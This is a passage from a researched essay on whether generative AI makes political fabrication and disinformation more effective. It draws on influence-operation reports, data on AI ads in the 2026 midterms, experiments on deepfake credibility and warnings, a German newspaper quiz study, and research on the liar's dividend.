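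Rewriting articles with AI also hid the copying. Anyone who searched for a sentence from one of DC Weekly's old articles could find the original, but the same search on a rewritten article found nothing. This made it easier for the site to look like an independent newspaper, which readers consider when deciding whether to believe a story such as the one about yachts.

The same people still ran the site for the same purpose, as the acceleration claim predicts. The BBC's exposure did not stop them, and within months several similar sites had appeared under the names of other American cities.

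### The fakes of 2024

Kapoor and Narayanan studied 78 cases from a *WIRED* list of AI use in the 2024 elections worldwide. These cases involved a much wider range of people than the professionals who ran DC Weekly. In 39 of them, nobody was trying to deceive. For example, a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a copy of his own voice to talk to voters, and Venezuelan journalists used AI presenters to avoid government retaliation. Four of the other cases were financial scams, which leaves 35 attempts to deceive people about politics.

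Fakes made without AI were far more common. The News Literacy Project, an American educational organisation, found them seven times as often as AI fakes in its collection of falsehoods about the 2024 US election. In Bangladesh the ratio was more than twenty to one. Some took almost no skill. For example, somebody cut the word "not" from a speech by the Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict victory for his opponent.

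This is good evidence that AI was unnecessary for most of the year's political fakes. Where one cut in a video does the job, fabrication was already easy, so AI does not make a new deception possible. But a list of known AI fakes leaves out any that nobody recognised, which would be the best ones. A similar list by the German Marshall Fund had 133 entries, although it began in September 2023. The comparison is also weak evidence about scenes that no simple edit could produce, and video generators were much worse in 2024 than they are now.

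Kapoor and Narayanan also priced each fake separately. A few hundred dollars is a modest price for one picture, but a thousand different versions at that price would cost a few hundred thousand dollars.

### What creators in India and Taiwan wanted from it

Variety is a large part of what propagandists value in generative AI. Creators and fact-checkers interviewed by Daepp and colleagues said that propagandists could already produce convincing pictures. AI gave them new wording, new languages and an easy way to turn text into video.

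An Indian influencer explained that if many accounts post the same caption to push a hashtag up the rankings, fact-checkers notice and people conclude that somebody has paid for it. ChatGPT produced more varied captions than a hired writer did, but the operators still paid people to post them because labour in India is cheap.

When one author words fifty posts differently, they look like the work of fifty people rather than one campaign, and readers reasonably give more weight to sources that seem independent. Daepp and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were more likely to see a real consensus in reworded posts than in copied ones. Posts can have this effect even if they contain no false statements.

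Mistakes in converting between mainland China's simplified characters and Taiwan's traditional ones had long helped Taiwanese investigators spot foreign operators, but AI removed this clue. Correct writing had been an ideal signal in Spence's sense, because it took Taiwanese people no extra effort and many impostors could not manage it. Language models made it easier for impostors alone, and a signal stops working when that happens. Fluency can occasionally give impostors away instead. Ethan Tu, who founded a popular Taiwanese forum, became suspicious of accounts that argued there and at the same time argued in English in the United States, because real Taiwanese users could not have switched languages so quickly and so well.

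Taiwanese fact-checkers saw content farms, which publish large amounts of cheaply made material to attract an audience they can sell, expand from text into video. This also made fakes harder to combat, because most video platforms have no tool for tracing a clip to its source and most fact-checking organisations still published their findings as articles.

The interviews are weaker evidence about how common deception is, because people who forge evidence for a living, especially anonymous or foreign operators, are less likely to agree to an interview. Many of the Indian creators worked under their own names and feared exposure, and one consultant made AI pictures of a candidate look like cartoons so that nobody would mistake them for photographs.

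### What AI companies see

AI companies' misuse reports mainly cover anonymous and foreign operators. OpenAI disrupted more than 40 networks between February 2024, when it began public reporting, and October 2025, though that total includes scammers as well as propagandists.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two Chinese campaigns. The people behind one probably worked for a private technology company with provincial governments as clients. They posed as Americans and complained that data centres were raising household electricity bills, often linking to real news reports. The other campaign produced cartoons and comments attacking American tariffs, with instructions to show Donald Trump but not China's leader, Xi Jinping.

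Most of the posts drew little or no visible engagement, and OpenAI found no sign that either campaign had spread beyond its own accounts. OpenAI has a large stake in the argument over data centres, which gives it a reason to draw attention to foreign critics, but it did not exaggerate their success.

The data-centre campaign also had little to add to existing opposition. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed building data centres in their area. Anyone who wanted to read complaints about data centres could already find plenty from real neighbours, which fits Simon, Altay and Mercier's argument that demand limits misinformation.

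Some operators try to build up a source's reputation rather than promote a particular story. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes Russian accounts that used ChatGPT to promote the International Burke Institute, which calls itself an "expert community" based in Israel. DC Weekly's background articles had a similar purpose.

AI companies see only the operations they catch, and only the part that passes through their own software. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that operators may use different models at different stages of their work. It also found that China's strategy for such operations favours Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, where the developer cannot monitor their use. Musser's calculation suggests that switching to them would add little to a campaign's cost. If a propagandist has no alternative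 to a monitored model, ideal monitoring can add from less than $1 million to about $3.5 million to the cost of a 10-million-post campaign, depending on how good the model is. If an open model nine-tenths as good is available, monitoring adds less than $250,000.

The campaigns that companies catch may therefore be the careless ones, so their failure does not show that undetected campaigns also fail. A hidden campaign with an enormous audience seems unlikely, because popular stories attract journalists, as the yacht story did. Many small campaigns that each influence a few hundred people would be much easier to miss.

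### Campaign advertisements in the 2026 midterms

American political campaigns, by contrast, spend heavily to get their fabrications noticed and usually put their names on them. Several times during 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, counted advertisements made at least partly with AI. *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* gives the May count, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) gives the September count, and Rogelberg reported the October count.

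| Count | AI ads found | Spent on showing them | From the Republican side | No AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | about $20 million | 70% of ads | 52% of ads |
| Early September | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% | 69% |
| To 11 October | 220 | over $137 million | 81% | over 70% |

*Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026), published after the election, reports that this spending was more than 3,000 times the 2024 total and that 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups.

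The ratio is so large mainly because campaigns spent almost nothing on such ads in 2024, when the Wesleyan researchers found less than $50,000. AI ads were still a small part of ad spending in 2026. Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* (2026) reports that campaigns for Congress and governor had spent just under $3 billion on advertising by 9 August. The $80 million in AI ads that the researchers had found by early September is equal to less than 3% of that.

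The counts are also too low, as the researchers say. They found ads through news reports, AI disclaimers and visible signs of AI, so they will have missed many subtle and unlabelled uses. Because searching for disclaimers makes labelled ads easier to find, the true share without a label is probably higher than the table shows. But an unlabelled ad isn't necessarily deceptive, since some used AI only to replace stock footage, such as a shot of two people shaking hands.

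Nearly all of this money paid for distribution. By October, spending on the average AI ad exceeded $600,000. A hypothetical saving of $20,000 on making each ad would be about 3% of the cost of showing it. In 1950, Senator Tydings's opponents also spent only a tiny part of their money on production.

The saving matters more to a candidate who posts videos online for free, because making them is most of the cost. One such candidate, Jonathan Lockwood, a former legislative aide, used AI ads more than any other candidate in Oregon in 2026, according to OPB (2026), and lost the Republican primary for a seat in Congress. Lockwood had a reputation as a "political bomb-thrower," though, and would probably have attacked opponents in some other way without AI.

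Republicans used AI much more than Democrats did, with pro-Democratic sponsors accounting for only 11% of the ads in the September count. Cheaper production cannot explain this difference, because both parties could buy the same software at the same price. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, thinks Republican voters are more likely to accept AI ads because their leaders have supported the technology.

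Campaigns also seem to fear backlash less than they did. *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) cites a November 2025 study that found campaigns had been wary of generative AI because they expected the press and the public to object. Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, which published the study, told Tuquero that the Trump administration's regular use of AI images was making the practice seem normal. If Ridout and Linzer are right, exposure became less damaging between 2024 and 2026 while fabrication became cheaper, and we cannot tell how much each change contributed to the jump in spending.

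### An old attack ad or a new kind of evidence?

James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, was a frequent target. An ad from his Republican opponent, Ken Paxton, showed a lifelike Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering a monologue about God and gender that he never gave. Talarico accused his opponents of "lying about a candidate in this race". A conservative group, Citizens for Sanity, showed him in a dress, singing about transgender children to the tune of "My Favorite Things". The group's AI ads appeared on Facebook users' screens about 1.4 million times.

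Many of the year's AI ads used methods that campaigns have used for generations. Republicans used AI to show their opponents with unpopular Democrats such as Hillary Clinton, as *The New York Times* reported in a passage quoted by Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026). The makers of the Tydings composite had cut and combined photographs to show Tydings with a Communist. Senator John Cornyn's video of a rival as a "show dog", which The Texas Tribune (2026) described, amounts to an animated political cartoon.

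Other ads relied on misquotation. Talarico had said that the southern border should have a "giant welcome mat out front, and a lock on the door". An ad from Citizens for Sanity showed him rolling out the mat for armed men but left out the lock. Paxton and other critics had often left it out too, without using AI.

The invented monologue gives voters what seems to be evidence from Talarico himself that he has strange beliefs about God, whereas an ordinary attack ad gives them only an accusation from Paxton, who wants to beat him. The war party in Parliament printed an invented speech by the Earl of Dorset in 1643 for the same reason. Printed speeches have always been easy to invent, but until recently a lifelike film of a living opponent was not. Adrian Shelley of the campaign group Public Citizen told Tuquero that such falsehoods would once have needed "a full movie studio". Kapoor and Narayanan's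 figure of a few hundred dollars is lower because it is what the fakes people actually made in 2024 would have cost, and most of those were simpler than a staged performance by a recognisable politician.

Paxton's campaign published its ad openly, though, whereas whoever made the Dorset speech hid. Voters who know the sponsor can discount the message, as they do with other attack ads, but only if they realise that the footage is false. The crayon and Bible in Paxton's ad are a strong hint. There was less of a hint in an ad from the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which showed an AI version of Talarico reading aloud posts that he really had written.

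A campaign that puts its name on an ad can't be exposed as the author, so it risks only that voters will object or that the ad will break a law. By June 2026, more than 30 states had passed laws on AI in political advertising, most commonly requiring a label, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). Enforcement tends to come late. In July, after the primary, Oregon was still investigating whether Lockwood's videos had broken its disclosure law. Texas bans political deepfakes only in the last 30 days before an election, and Citizens for Sanity released its videos in June.

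On balance, the midterms support the acceleration claim about who lies. Campaigns that had avoided AI footage in 2024 paid for AI footage in 2026, but parties and their allies had already been misleading voters without it. There is a stronger case that AI has changed what they can forge.

Spending figures don't measure whether the ads worked. Ridout expects some voters to absorb the false claims even when they recognise the AI. This is plausible, since people may remember a caricature even if they know it is exaggerated. But a campaign without AI would have used the same airtime for a different attack, so the ad with the invented monologue should be compared with an ordinary ad that makes the same accusation, rather than with no ad. If one extra television ad moves vote shares by about 0.02 percentage points, as in the estimate that Allcott and Gentzkow used, even an ad twice as persuasive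 as the one it replaced would add only another 0.02 points each time it aired.

Ridout also worries about voters who decide to believe nothing. A Texan who has watched fake videos of Talarico singing in a dress and preaching in the street, and knows they are fake, has good reason to doubt the next video of him, even if it is real.

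## How do audiences adjust their trust when they learn that fakes are easy?

A Texan who doubts every new video of James Talarico will reject some fakes and some genuine footage. A survey that included only fakes would record this as an improvement. Researchers also have to test people on genuine items to find out whether they have become better informed or merely more suspicious.

### Two readers who reject the same number of fakes

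Suppose Anna and Ben each look at ten fake and ten genuine news photographs. Both reject eight of the fakes, but Anna rejects two of the genuine photographs while Ben rejects eight. Anna shows discernment, but Ben shows none because he is as likely to reject a genuine photograph as a fake one.

Psychologists separate ability from suspicion with a method called signal detection theory. They convert each rejection rate into a z-score, which is 0 for a rate of 50%, about 0.84 for 80% and about −0.84 for 20%. They then calculate

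d′ = z(share of fakes rejected) − z(share of genuine items rejected)

c = −½ × [z(share of fakes rejected) + z(share of genuine items rejected)]

The statistic d′ measures how well a person can tell fakes from genuine items, and a score of zero means they cannot tell them apart. The statistic c measures bias, and a negative value means the person leans towards calling things fake.

| Reader | Fakes rejected | Genuine items rejected | Ability (d′) | Bias (c) |
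|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Ben | 80% | 80% | 0 | −0.84 |
| Carla, before a warning | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0 |
| Carla, after a warning | 80% | 63% | 0.51 | −0.59 |

Carla has learned that fakes are easy to make. This gives her a reason to be more suspicious but no new way to spot a fake, so c (her threshold for calling something fake) falls and d′ (her ability to tell fakes from real items) stays the same. Pure recalibration should produce this pattern in the data. A warning that leaves d′ unchanged has not necessarily failed, because the extra suspicion may be justified.

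Whether Carla's suspicion is justified depends largely on what share of the items she sees are fake. If half are fake, as in many experiments, suspicion lowers her share of correct judgements only from 60% to 58%. If 5 in 100 are fake, it lowers that share from 60% to 39%. Experiments with equal numbers of fake and genuine items therefore miss most of the harm that suspicion does to someone whose news is mostly true.

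Seeing more fakes does not seem to teach people to recognise them. In five experiments with 2,215 people, Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) found that the share of fakes had no significant effect on how well participants told real speeches from fake ones (*Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*).

Viewers can barely tell the best fake videos from real ones. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) showed 87 people 18 real clips and 18 AI clips without sound. Viewers correctly identified 64% of the real clips but only 43% of those that Google's Veo 3 had generated from written descriptions, which gives a d′ of about 0.2. They correctly identified 79% of the clips that another model had made by animating still pictures. Overall, viewers called about 47% of the clips AI-generated, when half of all the clips were. These averages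 do not support the paper's claim of a general bias towards assuming that footage is AI-generated.

### Is a fake video more convincing than a fake story?

Anyone could always invent a written story for almost nothing. If fabricated video convinces no more people than fabricated text, cheap video gives liars little they did not already have.

In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (2025), Barari, Lucas and Munger tested whether a deepfake video deceives more people than audio or text. In late 2020 they showed 5,724 Americans an imitation Facebook feed, which for some of them included an invented scandal about Senator Elizabeth Warren in one of the three formats. The video deceived 42% of the people who saw it, the audio 44% and the text 42%, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*.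 The video also did not make people dislike Warren significantly more than an ordinary attack ad did.

Hameleers (2024), in *Cheap Versus Deep Manipulation*, likewise found that fake political videos were no more credible than the same claims in text. Deepfakes were less credible than "cheapfakes" (videos made with ordinary editing) when both carried a similar anti-immigration message.

Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, reached a different result in an experiment with 2,085 people. Fake videos suggesting a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal substantially damaged an innocent politician's reputation, while text-only fakes did not. A journalist's fact-check removed much or all of the damage. A vivid scene may make people dislike a politician even if they don't quite believe it, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Barari and colleagues also measured feelings towards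 Warren and found little difference between video and text. Dan does agree with Hameleers on the point that matters most for the cost of fabrication, since videos made with ordinary editing did as much damage as those made with AI.

A fake's plausibility seems to matter more than its format. For *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate from Reality?* (2025), Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber made three deepfakes of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, and asked 601 Americans for their thoughts without mentioning fakery. When the fake Pelosi called for the parties to come closer together, 70% of viewers accepted the video as authentic. When she attacked her own party or praised her opponents, only 39% did. People who doubted those videos often said that Pelosi would never hold such views.

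Barari and colleagues saw the same pattern when they asked people to pick out deepfakes. Only 21% spotted the deepfake of Hillary Clinton making an uncontroversial point about tax, while 89% spotted the one of Donald Trump announcing his resignation just before an election.

In the forging example, readers also judged an accusation by how plausible it seemed before they saw any evidence. This is sensible and protects them from the most outrageous inventions, but it also makes them likely to reject a genuine recording that shows something surprising, which is when they would learn the most from it.

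### What warnings do to genuine videos

One test of the acceleration claim is whether the same item persuades people less once they know how easily someone could have faked it. Warning experiments come close to that test because researchers can show everyone the same genuine video and vary only what viewers have just read about fakes.

Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, ran two experiments in 2020. In one, an actor played a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils before conventional cancer treatment. Some of the 1,396 participants saw the real recording and others saw a deepfake version. A warning that computers could now make videos of people saying things they never said made participants more likely to call the video a deepfake. On a seven-point scale, their answers moved toward "deepfake" by 0.5 points for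 the deepfake and 0.73 points for the real recording.

The other experiment used a real clip from 2002 in which Mitt Romney, a Republican, promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. Among viewers who received no warning, 24% thought the clip was a deepfake, compared with 35% of those who were warned. The warning also made viewers 14 percentage points less likely to say, correctly, that Romney had ever supported access to abortion.

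This is clear evidence that people can recalibrate, but weaker evidence of how much they have done so in daily life. The warning appeared directly above the clip, and political deepfakes were rare in 2020. Someone who heard a similar warning on the news a month earlier might have forgotten it.

Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Doubt*, used a warning closer to what people might see online. In November 2023 they showed some of their 897 Canadian participants a two-minute video about how to make political disinformation with ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney. Participants then judged four genuine news items and four AI-made ones. The video made them about four percentage points more likely to call an item fake, with a similar effect on genuine and false news. Their ability to tell the two apart remained close to zero, with a d′ of 0.14 compared with 0.12 without the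 video. The result is fairly fragile, because the groups' raw answers differed significantly but the difference in c, the measure of response bias, could easily be due to chance.

Asking people whether a video is fake may also miss part of the effect. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed people a video of a fictional official who seemed to admit taking a bribe. A general warning about deepfakes did not make viewers of the genuine recording any more likely to call it fake. But it made them less sure that the official was guilty, lowering their average rating from 2.18 to 1.49 on a scale from −3 to 3. The groups had only about 40 people each, so the size of this drop is uncertain. If the drop is real, a warning can make a recording less convincing as evidence even when it doesn't make more people think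 the recording is fake.

People also rely on videos they know to be fake. In another of Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments, 52 people were warned that a particular video of an official confessing was a deepfake, watched it, and said they believed it was fake. More than half still used the confession to conclude that the official was guilty. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among 1,250 British participants. A specific warning reduced the effect of a deepfake witness's accusation against a politician but did not eliminate it. The scenarios were fictional, so some participants may have judged the accused as they would a character in a film. Even so, these results suggest that many people use evidence they know to be forged, whereas the signalling models assume that they ignore it.

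Teaching people how to spot fakes can work better than telling them that fakes exist. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) reports that brief tips about specific visual flaws improved detection of AI images without making people doubt authentic ones. In an article for The Conway Daily Sun, a researcher reports that written information and interactive games both helped people spot political deepfakes. Such training makes people better at telling fakes from authentic material (higher d′), not just readier to call things fake (lower c), but it works only while fakes have the flaws it teaches. The animated stills that most of Sarfraz and colleagues' viewers recognised had visible problems with motion, and better generators will produce fewer of them.

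### A quiz for newspaper readers

Survey experiments cannot show what people do once they become more doubtful. In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) followed readers of the respected German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* for months after a short quiz.

Between 25 February and 9 March 2025, the newspaper invited subscribers by email and a small share of website visitors through a pop-up, and 17,199 people took part. The researchers randomly chose about half of them to see three pairs of pictures and asked which picture in each pair was AI-generated. The others saw similar pairs of real photographs and had to say which countries they were taken in.

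The AI quiz was very hard. Participants got 28% of the answers right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing at random among "left", "right", "both" and "none". They got 88% right in the geography quiz.

The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations. Concern was already high, at about 5.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, so this amounts to about 0.2 points. Trust fell slightly for every source in the survey:

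| Source | Trust among geography-quiz takers (0–3) | Change due to AI quiz | Change as a share of trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Süddeutsche Zeitung* | 2.91 | −0.019 | −0.7% |
| ARD and ZDF (public broadcasters) | 2.80 | −0.023 | −0.8% |
| *Bild* (tabloid) | 0.82 | −0.049 | −6% |
| Instagram | 0.76 | −0.047 | −6% |
| TikTok | 0.26 | −0.020 | −8% |
| X | 0.25 | −0.031 | −12% |

The researchers could link about 6,000 participants to records of their visits and subscriptions. People who had taken the AI quiz visited the newspaper's pages about 2.5% more often over the next three days than they would have otherwise. They read more about politics and the economy, but no more about sport. The increase faded, and from the sixth day on the researchers could no longer distinguish it from zero.

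The effect on subscriptions lasted longer. After five months, people who had taken the AI quiz were 1.2 percentage points more likely to still subscribe. Because few readers cancel, this reduced the number of subscribers lost by about a third, from roughly four in every hundred to three. The researchers estimate that keeping these subscribers would be worth €456,000 a year to the newspaper. When asked directly, however, participants were not willing to pay more for news than before.

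### How a less trusted newspaper can gain readers

Campante and colleagues explain this with a model in which readers want accurate information. Each source's reports contain random error, and demand for a source falls as the variance of that error rises. Generative AI adds Δ to the variance of an ordinary source. A trustworthy source can check its material, which limits the increase to αΔ, where α is between 0 and 1.

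A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the newspaper can gain. Suppose a reader uses a newspaper with a variance of 1 and a social media feed with a variance of 2, and weights each in proportion to its precision (one divided by its variance). The newspaper gets 67% of the weight. AI then adds 2 to the feed's variance, raising it to 4. If the newspaper keeps out three-quarters of the new error, its variance rises only to 1.5. The reader now has good reason to trust both sources less, but the newspaper's share of the weight rises to 73%.

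If the newspaper keeps out only a quarter of the new error, its variance rises to 2.5 and its share falls to 62%. Because it started out twice as accurate as the feed, it must keep out at least half of the new error to keep its share from falling. A newspaper that started out four times as accurate would have to keep out at least three-quarters. Good newspapers can't rely on their past reputation, because the same added error reduces their accuracy by a larger proportion.

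In an extension of the model, newspapers choose how much to spend on preventing errors. Better newspapers spend more, and those that readers trust enough can charge higher prices. Reputation also protected a newspaper's credibility in the forging example, and employers on Freelancer.com relied more on workers' past records once tailored letters became less informative.

The trust figures fit this explanation but do not prove it. Trust fell most, relative to its starting level, for the sources that readers already distrusted. But measured in standard deviations, it fell by similar amounts for all six sources, and nobody knows how a point on a trust scale translates into a belief about accuracy.

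### How far the result extends

Almost half of the participants were 60 or older, and about 94% subscribed to the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, so they already had a source they trusted and paid for. The experiment therefore shows how an established newspaper can keep such readers, but provides little evidence about people who get their news from TikTok.

The newspaper also set the quiz, which may have reminded readers that its journalists know how to check a picture. A rival's quiz, or a fake that had fooled those journalists, might not have had the same effect. To address the concern that any entertaining quiz would bring readers back, the researchers showed that people who found the geography quiz hard did not visit more than those who found it easy. Readers also did not click on more articles about AI afterwards.

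The subscription result is a difference of 1.2 percentage points between groups of about 3,000 tracked subscribers each, or only about 37 cancellations. It is statistically significant, but the true effect could be much smaller. Campante and colleagues have since run a larger trial with about 150,000 subscribers and an article on spotting deepfake videos. Its registration, *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025), gives no results.

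A survey in February 2026 found no lasting rise in concern, with an estimated effect of the quiz of −0.02 standard deviations, and no change in trust. The survey used a different sample of 1,683 people, so it cannot show how the original participants' views developed. It was also a poor test of trust in the newspaper, because almost everyone gave the paper the highest possible score. One quiz most likely changes attitudes only briefly. The effect on subscriptions may have lasted longer because a reader who decides once not to cancel can stay subscribed for months without doing anything.

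These changes are tiny compared with the collapse of belief in the forging example. But audiences would reach that equilibrium only after finding out many times that they had believed a fake, and a warning or a quiz is a single reminder. Fakes are also still rare in most people's news, so it remains sensible to believe most of it. The experiments show that audiences respond in the direction that signalling theory predicts, but we cannot use them to measure how close audiences are to the new equilibrium.

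### Who is likely to adjust badly

People who trust no news source have none to turn to when they become more doubtful. Even the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*'s own readers showed a hint of this. The quiz worried light and heavy readers equally, but only heavy readers visited the newspaper more. *AI Misinformation and Trust in News* (Campante 2025) had planned to compare these groups but registered no prediction about which would respond more, so the finding needs repeating.

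Doubt about the news media in general may put people off news. *It's All Fake News* (Rasul, 2025) reports an experiment with 637 people in the United States in which perceptions of false information in traditional and social media lowered intentions to consume news from those sources and from AI. The German quiz made fakes look like a problem that came from outside the newspaper and that the newspaper could help solve, but people who think newspapers are also a source of fakes have little reason to subscribe to one.

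Some people are probably too suspicious already. Tulin and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Pfänder and Altay, which found that people are better at recognising false news as false than true news as true. In Tulin's own experiment, participants who had not heard of generative AI were more likely to call news fake, whether or not it was. General warnings could easily make such people worse at judging news, especially if most of what they read is accurate.

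Others overestimate their ability to spot fakes. KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* describes a Utah Valley University study in which almost 60% of people who saw a deepfake thought it was real, while only half recognised real videos as real. The most confident participants were three times as likely to be wrong. Such confidence is especially harmful because people who feel sure see no reason to check who published a video.

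Selective doubt among partisans may do the most political damage. Barari and colleagues showed people a genuine clip of Barack Obama, caught on an open microphone, suggesting that he would have more room to deal with Russia after his election. Half of Republicans believed it was authentic, compared with only 20% of Democrats. When the clip was a genuine one of Trump urging Americans to take precautions against COVID-19, 81% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats believed it. Hameleers and colleagues found no such partisan difference in their Pelosi experiment, so the bias may depend on the clip. Where the bias does occur, the voters a politician most needs to keep are the least likely to believe a genuine recording of a scandal.

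## Does cheap fabrication help politicians deny real evidence?

The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the gain from calling real evidence fake. In *Deep Fakes* (2019), they argue that this gain grows as the public learns about deepfakes, because a guilty person's claim that a real video is fake sounds more plausible to people who know that anyone can fake one.

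Chesney and Citron also describe a bolder method, in which the accused forges a recording that seems to prove their innocence. This is risky if journalists or experts might expose the forgery. Someone who calls a real recording fake doesn't have to forge anything, and benefits because someone else could have faked it cheaply.

### How much should a denial move a listener?

Suppose a recording seems to show a politician taking a bribe, and listeners think that a share s of such recordings are fake. Innocent politicians always deny the recording, and a share g of guilty ones do too. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the recording is fake, once the politician has denied it, is

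s / (s + (1 − s)g)

| Share of such recordings that listeners think are fake | Chance of a fake after a denial, if all guilty politicians deny | Chance of a fake after a denial, if half of them do |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 2% |
| 10% | 10% | 18% |
| 30% | 30% | 46% |

If every politician denies, guilty or innocent, listeners learn nothing from a denial and should not change their beliefs. Their doubt is higher in the bottom row only because they think fakes are more common. A guilty politician still has a reason to deny, because listeners who know that the innocent always deny would take an apology or silence as proof of guilt and drop their 30% doubt.

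If only half of guilty politicians deny a real recording, a denial is weak evidence of innocence. Listeners who think 1% of recordings are fake should raise that estimate to about 2% for a recording the politician denies, and those who think 30% are fake should raise it to about 46%.

The share of guilty politicians who deny a real recording probably depends on how common people think fakes are. Suppose a false denial is worth the risk of being disproved only if it leaves listeners thinking there is at least a 10% chance that the recording is fake. When listeners think 1% of recordings are fake, about 9% of guilty politicians deny. If more did, a denial would create less than 10% doubt and would not be worth the risk. When listeners think 5% are fake, 47% of guilty politicians deny, and when they think 10% or more are fake, all of them do.

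Between 1% and 10%, a denial always creates 10% doubt, but the share of guilty politicians who deny real evidence rises from one in eleven to all of them. In this example, cheaper fabrication first makes false denials more common and only later makes each one more persuasive.

The calculation uses the share of recordings that listeners expect to be fake, and their estimate can be wrong. If frequent warnings persuade people that 30% of recordings are fake when the true figure is 1%, guilty politicians benefit from the mistake. Listeners may also expect far fewer fakes from a newspaper than from an anonymous account.

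### Crying fake over text and video

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested such denials in five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each experiment used real scandals in which four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had made offensive or embarrassing remarks. Participants read about one scandal or, in two experiments, watched the genuine video. In four experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician, while others saw an invented statement calling the story false or the video a deepfake. One version of the statement stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and the other blamed political opponents.

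The two experiments that included video gave these results, in standard deviations of support for the politician:

| Type of denial | Text, Feb 2021 | Video, Feb 2021 | Text, Nov 2022 | Video, Nov 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stressing uncertainty | 0.19 | no clear effect | 0.24 | no clear effect |
| Blaming opponents | 0.15 | no clear effect | 0.21 | 0.14 |

A single denial had a fairly large effect when the scandal was reported in text. In the first experiment, 44% of those who read about the scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32–34% of those who also read a denial.

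In 2021 a convincing video was still much harder to fake than a written report, so the gap between text and video is consistent with denials working better against evidence that is easier to forge. But other explanations are possible. The denial of the video claimed that somebody had made a deepfake, which is a more elaborate story than that a report is false. Participants also found half of the videos somewhat familiar. With only about 420 people in each video group, the first experiment could easily have missed an effect of 0.1 standard deviations.

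The one clear effect on video appeared in the later experiment. By then the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22% to 8%, which fits Chesney and Citron's prediction. But that experiment also took place just after the midterm elections and recruited participants through a different company, and one positive result out of four is weak evidence of a trend.

It is also unclear whether the denials worked by changing what people believed. In the final experiment, which used only text and asked the clearest question, 44% of those who saw no response thought the politician had made the remark, compared with 35–36% of those who read a denial. The earlier experiments that compared denials with silence found no clear change in belief. Perhaps some people knew the story was true and liked the politician better for fighting back. Denials did not reduce trust in the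 media compared with silence.

### A newer test with video

Grohmann, Halle and Appel suspected it was too early to conclude that denials fail against video. In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (2026), they report an experiment from early 2024 with 182 people in Germany, most of them students. Each participant watched a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring their words, along with a claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read an invented statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised.

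Participants rated both politicians' leadership ability higher after the deepfake claim than after the apology. On a scale from 1 to 7, the ratings were 4.39 and 2.97 for one politician, and 4.07 and 3.01 for the other. People who read the claim were also more inclined to think that the video was fake.

But this comparison exaggerates the value of claiming a video is fake, because a politician who apologises has just admitted to being drunk at work. In the study's breakdown, greater suspicion of the video accounts for only 0.20 of the 1.22-point difference in ratings, or about a sixth, which suggests that confessing caused much of the difference. Claiming the video is fake would probably have a much smaller advantage over saying nothing.

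The responses from people who read the apology were more worrying. For one of the two politicians, they rated the video 4.09 on a scale where 4 means undecided about whether it had been manipulated. A confession removes all doubt in the Bayesian example, but these viewers remained unsure. The researchers had defined deepfakes just before asking, which may have encouraged suspicion.

Both teams collected their data before lifelike video generators such as Veo 3 were available, so the finding that denials mostly fail against video may be out of date. Grohmann and colleagues' study is too small and too different to settle whether it is. Dan's 2025 experiment suggests, though, that video still had a stronger effect than text.

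### Politicians who have blamed AI

In September 2025 a video showed someone throwing things out of an upstairs White House window. Time quoted a White House official's statement that a contractor had been doing regular maintenance while the president was away. Hours later Donald Trump told reporters that the video had "got to be fake" because the windows were heavy and sealed shut (Newsday, 2025). He added, "If something happens that's really bad, maybe I'll have to just blame AI", according to Newser's *Trump, WH Stories Differ on Items Tossed Out Window*. His own staff had in effect already confirmed that the video was real, and the White House did not answer a later message about the contradiction. Little was at stake, so the case shows how readily a politician can think of this excuse, but not whether it would save one in serious trouble.

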